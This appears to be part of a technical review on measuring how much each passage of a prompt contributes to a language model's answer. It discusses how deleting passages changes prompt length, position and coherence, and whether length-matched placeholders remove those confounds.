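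The results for Claude are harder to use. Its published scores on VarSum and HumanEval match each other at every length, including the baseline, so at least one row is probably a copying error. On MMLU, Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that Claude refused or answered in the wrong format, more than that it failed to solve the problems. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a later paper that pads prompts for gpt-oss-20b in a similar way, counts wrong numbers separately from missing answer lines, which would catch such cases.

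Newer models show small losses in accuracy on plain document questions when mostly unrelated documents are added to the prompt. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents, each with the source document alone and again with two or four mostly unrelated documents of 10 to 40 pages added. Four extra documents roughly tripled the length of the typical prompt. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.8% for gpt-5-mini, from 73.3% to 71.1% for gemini-3.5-flash and from 74.4% to 70.7% for grok-4.3. The largest drop amounts to ten questions in a single run.

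Two other papers found similar robustness to padding. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) lengthened each item in a batch with filler such as "The sky is blue" and found no substantial change in performance. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), the Gemini models' scores stayed fairly stable across eight kinds of padding, but some other models did much worse with English text than with other padding.

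Difficult reasoning problems are more sensitive to prompt length. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five models lost accuracy, from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The models also wrote 14% to 51% less reasoning before answering. Most of the reduction came after the first candidate answer, where a model normally checks its work.

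In a further experiment, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Gemma 4 31B, told the model to check everything again, and let it continue the same reasoning with or without the Shakespeare in its prompt. It scored 68.3% with the Shakespeare and 71.8% without. If a tester deletes an irrelevant passage and lets a reasoning model answer afresh, the answer could therefore improve simply because the model checked its work more thoroughly.

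Benchmarks of very long prompts report larger declines, which researchers at the database company Chroma named "context rot" in 2025. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models got significantly worse at tracking changing information and learning patterns as prompts got longer. But longer prompts in tracking tasks probably also contain more changes to track, so length itself may not have caused the decline.

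### Removing text instead of adding it

Padding experiments lengthen a short prompt, whereas a deletion shortens a long one. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) cut long prompts to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length using two methods. One cut text from the middle regardless of its content, and the other cut only distracting material, keeping everything needed for the answer.

The two main tests were BABILong, which hides short facts about people and objects in the text of books, and GraphWalks, which lists the links in a network and asks which points lie within a given number of steps. In both, a program can identify the necessary text. For GraphWalks, Arjmandi recomputed the answer from the shortened list and got the correct result for all 550 problems in the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed as follows when only 25% of the prompt remained:

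| Model | BABILong, middle cut | BABILong, distractors cut | GraphWalks, middle cut | GraphWalks, distractors cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.138 | +0.083 | −0.352 | +0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.175 | +0.104 | −0.427 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.433 | +0.008 | −0.407 | −0.041 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.613 | +0.017 | −0.397 | +0.040 |

Cutting the middle of the prompt usually removed the information needed to answer. All the facts survived in only 0.8% of the BABILong prompts, and the answer survived in 26% of the GraphWalks prompts. The large drops in performance came from this missing content. An experimenter who attributed them to length would conclude that shortening the prompt hurts Haiku and Sonnet on BABILong, when shortening by itself helped them.

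When only distractors were deleted, the two smaller models scored higher on BABILong and the two stronger models' scores hardly changed. None of the GraphWalks changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Haiku's score on the uncut GraphWalks prompts differed by 0.044 between two runs, so changes as small as those for Opus and GPT-5.5 could easily be noise.

Arjmandi attributes the flat results on BABILong to Opus and GPT-5.5 already being at their ceiling. That fits GPT-5.5, which started at 0.933, but Opus started at 0.725. On two of the harder question types with 32,000-token prompts, Opus scored 0.40 and 0.50 and still gained nothing from the cuts, though each result comes from only 20 prompts. Opus may instead be unaffected by this kind of irrelevant text.

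The one significant loss was on MRCR, in which a user makes the same request several times during a long conversation and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. Removing only the turns classed as unnecessary lowered Sonnet's score by 0.112. Arjmandi attributes this to conversational context that the definition of necessary text left out. If so, the loss came from the content or coherence of the deleted turns, and the shorter prompt may have helped at the same time.

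Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two small models with much longer prompts, built from passages of 100 to 150 tokens. They shortened prompts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by removing either on-topic distractors or random Wikipedia passages, and accuracy rose almost equally either way. They conclude that most of the gain came from the shorter prompt. This is some of the best evidence that length has an effect regardless of the removed text's content, but it is hard to reconcile with their own attention measurements, which imply that on-topic tokens cause nearly all the harm. One possible reason is that the measurements used a repeated sentence as the weak distractor, and random Wikipedia passages may compete more strongly for attention than a repeated sentence does.

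Removing passages also reduces their number, which may matter separately from length. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant information constant. More documents reduced performance by up to 20%, although Qwen2.5 showed no such effect.

### Which way does length push the score?

If a tester measures accuracy and a shorter prompt produces more correct answers, the length term in the sum is negative, so useful passages score too low and useless ones score below zero. For example, cutting the distractors raised Haiku's average on BABILong from 0.196 to 0.279. Treated as one passage, the distractors would have a deletion score of −0.083.

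A negative score can also be a content effect, since a misleading passage lowers accuracy because of what it says. The findings on competing text suggest that this effect will often account for the larger part of the negative score when the deleted passage is on the same topic as the question.

If the tester measures the log-probability of the original answer, the direction of the effect also depends on whether that answer was right. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.80 and a wrong one with probability 0.20, and deleting an irrelevant passage changes these to 0.85 and 0.15. If the original answer was right, the passage scores ln(0.80/0.85), or −0.06. If it was wrong, the passage scores ln(0.20/0.15), or +0.29, as though it had supported the wrong answer.

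Averaged over the answers this model would give, the score is 0.80 × (−0.061) + 0.20 × 0.288, or about +0.009. The average can never be negative when the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, because it is then

$$\sum_R p(R \mid C, Q)\,\log \frac{p(R \mid C, Q)}{p(R \mid C \text{ without passage } i, Q)}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. A useless passage can therefore get a negative score for one answer, but its average over sampled answers is zero or higher. The average can be negative if the tester keeps only the correct answers or always takes the most probable one. We should therefore expect more negative scores in an attribution study that drops wrong answers from its dataset than in one that keeps them.

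### From thousands of tokens to one passage

The large effects above all come from adding or removing thousands of tokens, whereas a passage in the running example has 150. For a rough comparison, the table below shows each loss spread evenly over the added text. The figures for OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are losses in log-probability that Liu measured directly with neutral text. The other two are calculated from accuracy, treated as the probability of the answer.

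| Model and test | Irrelevant tokens added | Fall in log-probability | Average per 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, finding a code | about 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU with whitespace between | 3,750 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| grok-4.3, four extra documents | about 60,000 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, finding a code | about 8,000 | at most 0.006 | 0.0001 |

OLMo-2-1B was the exception among the five models in Liu's test, but its figure of 0.04 is still small compared with the 0.69 that a passage scores when removing it halves the probability of the answer. For grok-4.3, the estimate is far below the effect of moving a passage by one place, which is roughly 0.013. As with position, a small loss on every token of a long response could still add up to a noticeable score.

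Arjmandi's results also suggest that small cuts have little effect. Removing the first quarter of the BABILong prompts, all of it distracting text, changed no model's score by more than 0.008. Nearly all of Haiku's gain came from the last step, when the prompts were cut from 50% to 25% of their original length.

The even spread is least reliable for very short prompts, where the first few irrelevant tokens seem to matter most. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 irrelevant tokens, and 46% with 16,000. The first 128 irrelevant tokens therefore had a quarter of the effect of the next 16,000 or so.

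Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that putting "Computers are useful" in front of "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's raw score (before conversion into probabilities) for "Berlin" by 1.1. In the small open models they studied, they traced part of such losses to certain attention heads that attended to the added text and passed on less from the question.

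Deleting one of 20 passages still leaves plenty of irrelevant text in the prompt, but if there are only two passages, deleting one may remove all of it. The length effect could then be much larger than the table suggests. It will also be larger when the passages are long. For example, deleting a 20,000-token web page from an agent's prompt changes its length about as much as the padding experiments did.

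Passage length affects rankings only when the passages differ in length. At the Llama rate of 0.008 per 150 tokens, if the original answer was correct, a 600-token passage would score about 0.03 lower than a 50-token passage whose content had the same effect. That difference could reorder passages with scores near zero, but it would rarely displace a passage that the answer depended on.

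## What happens to the meaning of the text that remains?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the coherence effect with a three-sentence text: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie in the full text, but deleting the second sentence makes it refer to John.

Suppose a tester asks a model, "Who sometimes visits San Francisco, John or Charlie?" The deletion test might then go as follows:

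1. With all three sentences in the prompt, the model answers "Charlie" with probability 0.90.
2. The tester deletes the middle sentence, which leaves "John lives in Boston. He sometimes visits San Francisco."
3. The model now answers "John", and the probability of "Charlie" falls to 0.05.
4. The middle sentence gets a deletion score of ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89.

The model interpreted both prompts correctly. But "John" is a wrong answer about the original text, and the high score makes it look as if the middle sentence states who visits San Francisco, when it only states where Charlie lives.

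The same deletion also distorts answers about John. If the question is whether John ever visits San Francisco, the right answer is "unknown" given the full text and "yes" after the deletion. The middle sentence therefore gets a positive score for an answer about John, even though it doesn't mention him.

### What can break

Pronouns are only one of the links that a deletion can cut. In the examples below, the deleted part is in italics.

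| What breaks | Original text | What the remaining text implies |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | The pump is old. *The valve is new.* It cost $900. | The pump cost $900. |
| Connective | The drug lowered blood pressure. *It also caused bleeding.* Therefore, the agency rejected it. | The agency rejected the drug because it lowered blood pressure. |
| Definition given once | *"Sales" here means sales in Asia.* Sales were $4 million. | Total sales were $4 million. |
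| Numbering or labels | 1. Register. *2. Pay the fee.* 3. Wait ten days. Students skip step 2. | After renumbering, students don't have to wait. |
| Order of events | Ana chaired the board. *Ben replaced her in May.* In June, the chair signed the contract. | Ana signed the contract. |
| Linking fact in a two-step question | Lena works at the Aldo lab. *The Aldo lab is in Turin.* | Nothing false, but the text no longer shows which city Lena works in. |

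Deleting single words damages meaning on a smaller scale. *Telegraph English* (2026), which proposes a compressed notation for prompts, points out that word-level deletion can separate a number from its unit. It can also remove a "therefore", so the text no longer states how two statements are related.

Most sentences depend on the text around them for some of their meaning. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked annotators to rewrite single Wikipedia sentences so that they would keep their meaning when read alone. About 30% of the sentences needed no change, over 60% needed edits, and roughly 10% could not be fixed with small edits. Connectives caused few of the problems, and only 3.5% of 200 examples contained one that had to be removed. In a pilot study, news and fiction were harder to rewrite this way than Wikipedia.

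These figures overstate how often a single deletion breaks something. A sentence that uses "her" may follow five that name the woman, and deleting one of those five usually leaves the reference intact.

A HotpotQA example in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' paper shows how deleting one sentence could change what the next one refers to. The question was which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and Llama-3-70B correctly named Steven Wilson and the album *Grace for Drowning*. The top ContextCite score, 7.96, went to a sentence that begins "It was released" and gives the date. The sentence before it, which names the album and the artist, scored 4.88. If the prompt had no document titles, deleting the earlier sentence would put "It was released" directly after a sentence about King Crimson's tour for the album *THRAK*, and the date would seem to belong to *THRAK*.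 The actual prompt keeps the document's title, so "It" still has the right album above it, but the title does not name the artist.

### Is a lost antecedent a confound?

When a deletion removes a pronoun's antecedent, the word or phrase it refers to, there is a good case for counting that loss as part of what the deleted passage contributed. "He" identifies nobody by itself, and the middle sentence supplied the name. To prove that Charlie visits San Francisco, a reader would have to quote both sentences. The case is even stronger for a linking fact, such as where the Aldo lab is, because deleting it directly removes information the model needed.

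"Charlie lives in New York" would have received about the same score if it had been replaced with "Charlie dislikes cheese" or any other sentence that introduced Charlie at that point. The score therefore reflects the sentence's role in the text more than the fact it states.

Each view fits a different part of the score. Consider a version in which the pronoun points to nobody: "John lives in Boston. Someone sometimes visits San Francisco." Suppose the model now gives "Charlie" a probability of 0.50. The score then splits into

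$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.50} + \ln\frac{0.50}{0.05} = 0.59 + 2.30$$

The 0.59 comes from losing the middle sentence's information, which helped identify the visitor. The 2.30 comes from a false statement about John that appears only when the text on either side of the deleted sentence is joined. It seems reasonable to call the first a content effect and the second a coherence effect. With these invented numbers, the coherence effect makes up most of the score, but a different neutral sentence would change the split.

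A tester who wants to know how the system would behave in use without a passage has less reason to count the false statement. Search engines leave out whole documents and rarely return a page with one sentence missing from the middle, so a deletion that makes "He" refer to John creates a text the system would almost never encounter.

### Words, sentences, paragraphs and documents

The smaller the passages, the more their meanings depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested single words as passages, using Llama-3-8B and questions about short texts such as football reports. Their method, ContextCite, still matched or beat the other attribution methods, but its linear model predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately than when the passages were sentences. They suggest two possible reasons: an answer may depend on many words at once, and words depend on each other more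 than sentences do.

A simple case shows how dependence spoils a linear fit. Suppose the rescaled probability of the answer is high only when k particular passages are all present, and equally low whenever any of them is missing. If each passage stays with probability one half, the best linear model explains this share of the variation:

$$\frac{k}{2^k - 1}$$

The figure is 100% for one passage, 67% for two, 43% for three and 27% for four. The answer may need several words from "Nedney kicked a 26-yard field goal" together, but the whole sentence is a single passage.

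The sentences about Charlie and San Francisco are a case of k = 2. Deleting either one removes the whole effect, so single deletions attribute all of it to each sentence, while the linear model attributes half to each. In ContextCite's random deletions, the meaning of the third sentence also varies across the runs that keep it. "He" refers to Charlie in half of those runs, John in a quarter and nobody in a quarter.

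Paragraphs keep most pronouns and connectives together with the text they depend on. Independent documents, such as search results from different websites, rarely refer to each other. Deleting one can still disrupt their labels or break a chain of facts that runs through two documents, as HotpotQA questions require. However, a document's score doesn't show which of its sentences mattered. Deleting a document also has larger position and length effects than deleting a sentence, because it removes more text.

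Turns of a conversation depend heavily on one another, even though they look like natural units. *TPBench* (2026) examined dialogues in which the user changes a request partway through. The turn with the change lacked the complete final value in 68 of 128 dialogues from one collection and 34 of 161 from another. The system's reply often confirmed or restated the value. The evidence, counting both the change and the turns that contained the answer, covered more than one turn in 106 dialogues from the first collection and 120 from the second.

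### What shuffling does to a model's answers

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested the effect of coherence by shuffling irrelevant text. The researchers hid a sentence in a long stretch of essays or research papers and asked a question that it answered. The filler either kept its natural order or had all its sentences shuffled, which preserved the topic but removed the argument. They ran both versions at eight lengths, with the hidden sentence in 11 positions, on 18 models including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

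All 18 models did better with the shuffled filler. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the hidden sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. They suggest that the structure of a text affects how attention works, but they did not test this.

Chroma sells a database for selecting what goes into a prompt, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts cause trouble. That interest doesn't obviously favour either outcome of the shuffling test, and the code is public. A more important limitation is that the hidden sentence made sense without any context. Shuffling damaged only the irrelevant text, so the result suggests that a break in such text does little harm. The test didn't cover breaks that affect the sentence with the answer.

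Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, found something similar with invented biographies. As tasks got harder, models found a fact more easily in unrelated text than among other biographies. But the other biographies also contain rival facts in the same format, so the difference may come from competition between facts, which sharply lowered accuracy in Liu's tests with secret codes.

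Relevant text can also remain useful when it is heavily reordered. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models a finished chain of reasoning with its lines in random order, and accuracy hardly fell. Even with all the words scrambled, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 90% of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly and GPT-OSS-120B answered 62%, far more than without the reasoning. But a chain of reasoning often states its results several times, so the models may have found the answer in the text without following the argument.

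In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling the arguments in a logic task affected two 2024 models in opposite ways, raising GPT-4o's score by 8 points and lowering Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16. GPT-4o's score rose because most of the correct answers were "no" and it answered "yes" less often after shuffling, not because it reasoned better. Accuracy can therefore hide a coherence effect or even reverse its apparent direction.

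The effects on log-probabilities are smaller. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how well Llama-3.1-8B predicted 30 tokens from the middle of a document, given up to 1,024 tokens of the preceding text. The order of the preceding sentences mattered mainly within about 100 tokens of the predicted text. Further back, which sentences were present still mattered, but their order hardly did. If this carries over to a 3,000-token prompt, a break between passages 9 and 11 should have little direct effect on an answer that comes about 1,500 tokens later. But Barenholtz averaged over ordinary prose, and the answer to a question can depend on a fact distorted by the deletion.

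### What broken references cost

Barenholtz also deleted preceding sentences one at a time. In fiction, deleting one of the first two sentences hurt prediction slightly more than its distance from the predicted text would suggest, perhaps because opening sentences introduce characters who reappear later. The extra harm was about a tenth of the effect of deleting an average sentence, and it did not appear in TED talks. Writers repeat names often enough that deleting one sentence seldom removes every antecedent for a later reference.

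A model may not detect that a reference is now wrong. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave ten language models short Dutch texts, some of them incoherent. In the incoherent texts, an unrelated word that matched the critical word interfered with the models' predictions, much as it misleads human readers. John is a similar match for "He", so the model has no obvious sign of the error. The study could still read information about coherence from the models' internal states, and *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) found that the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B shifted further as more sentences changed places. The Qwen experiment used a prompt about coherence, whereas a model answering a question has no such reminder. A separate benchmark, AbsenceBench, tests whether models detect missing text at all.

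The reverse experiment makes references clearer than they were. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, had GPT-4o-mini replace pronouns and abbreviations with full names, then tested seven small models on the original and rewritten texts:

| Test | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Belebele (multiple choice) | 0.1 points | 7.8 points |
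| SQuAD 2.0 (short answers) | 3.2 points | 40.0 points |

Qwen2.5-7B's 40-point gain, from 39.8 to 79.8, seems too large to come from pronouns whose antecedents were already in the text. Rewriting may also have changed how the models phrased their answers or how often they declined to answer. The other two tests suggest that pronouns cause small models some difficulty, but not much when the antecedent is available.

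Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) tested sentences with missing antecedents in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*. They rewrote the evidence sentences for HotpotQA questions to stand alone and gave them to a question-answering system. Rewriting them raised exact-match accuracy from 72.6% to 74.5%. Replacing only the pronouns and other references left it at 72.6%, so the small gain came from restoring other background.

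An average loss of two points is compatible with a large effect on a few questions. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *eTracer* that surrounding text matters much more for judging whether a source sentence contradicts a statement. They trained two versions of a small model on this task. The version that saw each pair of sentences in isolation scored 70.0 out of 100, and the version that saw the full text scored 89.2. They attribute the difference to evidence spread over several sentences and to contrasts between similar sentences. Deleting a neighbouring sentence could therefore change how a model uses the one that remains, even if every pronoun still has its antecedent.

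### Deleting linked sentences together

The simplest repair is to delete the sentence about San Francisco along with the sentence about Charlie. No false statement about John can then arise, but the score belongs to the pair. A second run that deletes only the third sentence helps to separate them:

$$\text{score}(2 \text{ and } 3) - \text{score}(3) = \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } 3) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } 2 \text{ and } 3)$$

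The right-hand side compares two prompts that both lack the dangling "He". It measures the effect of the middle sentence when the third is absent, so it leaves out whatever the two sentences contribute together.

Someone also has to find the links, and the groups can become very large. In a biography that names its subject once and then writes "she" for 40 sentences, deleting the first sentence would mean deleting the entire text. The score would then be of little use for judging any one sentence.

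### Rewriting sentences to stand alone

A tester can instead replace "He" with "Charlie" before the test. Choi and colleagues require a rewritten sentence to make sense without context and to be true under the same conditions as the original sentence in context. Their annotators replaced pronouns, completed names, removed connectives and added phrases such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival".

This took them four minutes per sentence on average. The HotpotQA prompts in the ContextCite experiments average 42 sentences, so rewriting one prompt by hand would take nearly three hours. Language models are much faster, and Deng and colleagues report that GPT-4o could make 93% of sentences stand alone. But a model can misread a reference and state the mistake as fact. A typical sentence also needs about six extra words, or about 250 for a 42-sentence prompt.

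The tester is then studying a different prompt from the one that produced the answer. Before deleting anything, it makes sense to check that the answer is about as probable under the new prompt as it was under the original.

Rewriting also decides in advance whether a sentence gets credit for supplying an antecedent. Once the third sentence reads "Charlie sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the middle sentence should hardly change the answer, so the middle sentence scores close to zero. That is the right result if the tester wants to credit only the sentence that states the fact, but if the name counts as part of the middle sentence's contribution, rewriting has copied that contribution into the third sentence. The same happens to a definition when the rewriter copies it into every sentence that uses the term.

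### Cutting at discourse boundaries

Linguists divide texts into elementary discourse units (EDUs), usually clauses or short sentences, and describe how the units relate. *From Context to EDUs* (2025) numbers these units and arranges them in a tree, where each branch covers an unbroken stretch of text. A tester could delete a whole branch, removing a claim together with its reasons and examples.

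The relations also indicate which units are safe to remove. Deng and colleagues use an older rule from linguistics, which treats unit B as subordinate to unit A if a reader can understand A about equally well without B. Deleting only subordinate units should do little damage to the remaining text, but it doesn't test the main claims. To test a main claim, the tester has to delete it along with its subordinates.

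This method needs software or a language model to divide the text, and errors in the division carry over into the scores. When two people checked 50 texts that GPT-4o had divided, they judged that the units kept their meaning in 86% of cases and preserved the coherence of the text in 96%. The branches also differ greatly in length, so deleting a longer one causes a larger length effect. And because each branch is an unbroken stretch of text, it can't consist of just a definition on page 1 and the sentence on page 9 that relies on it.

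## Do length-matched placeholders remove the confounds?

In theory, replacing passage 10 with 150 tokens of other text avoids the position and length effects. But the new text has its own effects, which depend on what text the tester chooses.

### What to put in the gap

All six kinds of filler below keep the prompt's length and the positions of the remaining tokens constant if they have as many tokens as the deleted passage. They differ in what else they preserve and what they add.

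| Placeholder | What else it preserves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Nothing | A far longer run of blanks than ordinary text contains |
| A neutral phrase, repeated ("The sky is blue.") | Normal grammar | A conspicuous pattern |
| A marker such as "[removed]", repeated | Nothing | The information that something is missing |
| Random words | Normal vocabulary | Text without grammar, perhaps with words related to the answer |
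| An unrelated passage | Normal prose | Facts, names and numbers of its own |
| The same passage with its key fact changed | Topic, style and most references | A false statement that supports a different answer |

Only the last kind of placeholder does much to preserve coherence. In the earlier text about John and Charlie, "He" still refers to Charlie if "Charlie lives in Chicago" replaces "Charlie lives in New York". With blanks or "The sky is blue" in its place, "He" can only refer to John, and with an unrelated sentence about a third man, "He" refers to that man.

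A filler can also match a passage's length but draw less attention. For the attention heads in question, the scores that Gao and colleagues measured imply that passage 10 gets 39.1% of the attention when the 19 other passages are on topic, and 40.4% after the tester deletes one of them. If the tester instead replaces that passage with 150 tokens of a repeated sentence, passage 10 gets 150/(150 + 2,700 × e^−2.5 + 150 × e^−8.5), which is also 40.4%, because the repeated sentence draws almost no attention. An on-topic passage without the answer would keep the share at 39.1%, but it might contain misleading facts.

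### Counting tokens instead of words

Each token has its own position number, so the filler has to match the passage in tokens. Suppose passage 10 has 110 words and 150 tokens, and the filler is a word that takes up two tokens. Then 110 copies match the word count but take up 220 tokens. Everything after passage 10 moves 70 tokens later, whereas deletion would have moved it 150 tokens earlier. The mismatch can be much larger in code, where a string such as `total=sum(x[1:])` counts as one word but several tokens.

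Models split text into tokens differently, so the tester has to recount for each model. Counting in the assembled prompt is safest, because characters at the edge of the filler can merge with the neighbouring text into one token. The tester can then check that passage 11 starts at the same token number as in the original prompt. In a model that merges fixed blocks of tokens, such as DeepSeek-V4, an error of one token changes how all the later text is grouped.

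### "Acknowledged", once or many times

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues compared a short placeholder with a long one. They started with 627 tasks of six kinds, including function calls, code, database queries and mathematics. A simulated user revealed each task over several turns to five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They then replayed the same user messages, but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model generate only a new final answer.

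Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change could have come from losing the content of the replies or from the shorter prompt. To separate the two, the researchers selected 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and task, before seeing any results from the longer placeholder. In these, they also repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the reply it replaced. The 264 conversations with usable results gave:

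| Comparison | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short placeholder against original replies | +.069 | .024 to .115 |
| Word-matched placeholder against original replies | +.068 | .027 to .110 |
| Word-matched against short placeholder | −.001 | −.039 to .035 |

The gain therefore seems to have come from removing the replies' content. But the last interval still includes average length effects of almost .04 in either direction, more than half the whole gain. An average near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. In the full set of conversations, the short placeholder raised scores on function calls by .223 and lowered scores on code by .133. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by .149.

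The long placeholder matched the text it replaced in number of words (strings of characters between spaces). But when Li and colleagues checked the available Qwen3-14B conversations, they found that the token counts differed substantially, so the placeholder held length only roughly constant.

The result may not carry over to retrieved passages either. The replaced text was the model's own earlier replies, which can contain premature answers that the model later sticks to. The experiment also replaced all the replies at once, whereas a deletion score concerns one passage. A history in which every assistant reply is "Acknowledged" may itself affect how the model answers.

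Some of the gain could also come from running the model again. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the most probable token, but their results still varied between runs. They took 60 cases in which replacing a single reply had a large effect and ran each three times in total. Only 43 gave the same result (better, unchanged or worse) every time. This variation is a particular problem when researchers select conversations that went badly, because some will go better on a second try whatever the prompt contains.

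For 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations, the researchers therefore also regenerated the final answer with the history unchanged. Compared with this rerun, the short placeholder raised the average score by .358 and the word-matched one by .367. Rerun noise does not explain gains of that size. They are much larger than the .069 in the main comparison, probably because these conversations had already gone badly. A deletion score based on the log-probability of a stored answer avoids most of this noise, since the model doesn't write a new answer.

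### Thirty copies of one word

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, compared deletion directly with length-matched filler. Each prompt contained 30 copies of a noun, followed by "The word I keep thinking about is", and Wang measured the probability that the same noun came next. In four open models, Wang then deleted the 30 copies or replaced them with other words. The average probabilities were:

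| Model | 30 copies | Block deleted | 30 random nouns | "table" 30 times | 30 related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | .260 | .001 | .001 | .001 | .031 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .062 | .000 | .000 | .000 | .012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .109 | .000 | .001 | .000 | .013 |
| OLMo-2-7B | .042 | .000 | .001 | .000 | .013 |

Deletion and unrelated filler seem to give the same result, but this is weak evidence about length effects. Once all 30 copies are gone, nothing in the prompt makes that particular noun likely, with or without 30 other words. The noun's probability is already close to zero, so a harmful length effect could barely lower it.

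The small remaining probabilities can still differ a lot on a logarithmic scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability was below .0005 after deletion and between .0005 and .001 with random nouns. These averages give a score above 5.4 for deletion and between 4.7 and 5.4 for random nouns.

In a pilot, Wang avoided the problem by stating the answer at the start of the prompt, then inserting a block of words and asking for the answer. When the block contained random nouns or "table", the correct answer had a probability of .13 to .45, depending on the model. The pilot did not test a prompt without a block, so it doesn't show how filler compares with deletion.

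These experiments involved single words and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Unlike a chatbot, ModernBERT-large also fills in blanks using the text on both sides. We can therefore infer little from the sizes of the effects about how a large current model would use a retrieved document.

The result for related words probably carries over in some form. Although the noun was not among them, these words raised its probability to between .012 and .031, and the combined probability of its synonyms to between .10 and .32. A tester who uses random words or an unrelated passage should therefore check that nothing in it suggests the answer.

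Repetition may also attract attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B's last layer, the share of attention on the repeated block rose from .11 with three copies of the noun to .47 with 30. Wang measured this with copies of the answer word, so a repeated neutral phrase may attract much less, as Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest.

### Missingness bias

The main objection to placeholders is that no filler is neutral. Researchers met this problem in image recognition before they met it in language models. To find out which parts of a photo a model relied on, they would black out patches and see whether its label changed. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the black squares themselves changed the labels. As they blacked out more of each photo, the image model ResNet-50 increasingly answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". With a quarter of the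 photo covered, its new labels were mostly unrelated to what was still visible.

Jain and colleagues named this effect missingness bias. It also distorted a common method for scoring the parts of an image. When they ran the method with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked parts overlapped between colours hardly more than random selections would have.

A language model learns from ordinary documents, which rarely contain 150 blanks in a row or one word repeated 75 times. A prompt with such filler is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so the model's response may reflect the strangeness of the filler more than the loss of the passage.

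For images, Jain and colleagues recommended models that divide a picture into tokens, so that the tester can leave out the unwanted ones. This works well because each remaining token keeps a code for its original place in the picture. Leaving tokens out of an ordinary prompt moves the later ones to earlier positions, so the same method brings back the position effect in language models.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the bias in text as well. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice medical questions and replaced some of the words with "UNKWORDS". Let p(k) be the share of questions for which the model picks option k when the text is complete, and q(k) the share after the replacement. Then

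$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_k q(k)\,\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

Suppose the model picks each of four options 25% of the time before the replacement. After it, the model picks A 55% of the time and the others 15% each. The bias is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.25) + 3 × 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.25), or about 0.20.

This measure doesn't separate the effect of the filler from the loss of content. A medical question with half its words missing may no longer contain the information needed to answer it. If the model tends to choose A when information is missing, the measured bias rises even if "UNKWORDS" is a neutral filler. The measure can also miss a real effect, because it is zero whenever changes in individual answers cancel out.

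Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies, including leaving words out, hiding them from attention and retraining the model on damaged inputs. Retraining still left biases of 0.17 and 0.15 on the two sets of medical questions, and it produces a different model from the one the tester wanted to explain. Their own method applies a linear correction to the model's output scores without changing the model. It often did better than the other remedies across images, text and tables.

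The correction is hard to use for context attribution because it requires a fairly short, fixed list of possible answers. It is also trained to recover the original answer from the scores for a damaged input, so it could cancel some of the content effect that a deletion test is meant to measure.

### Marked and unmarked gaps

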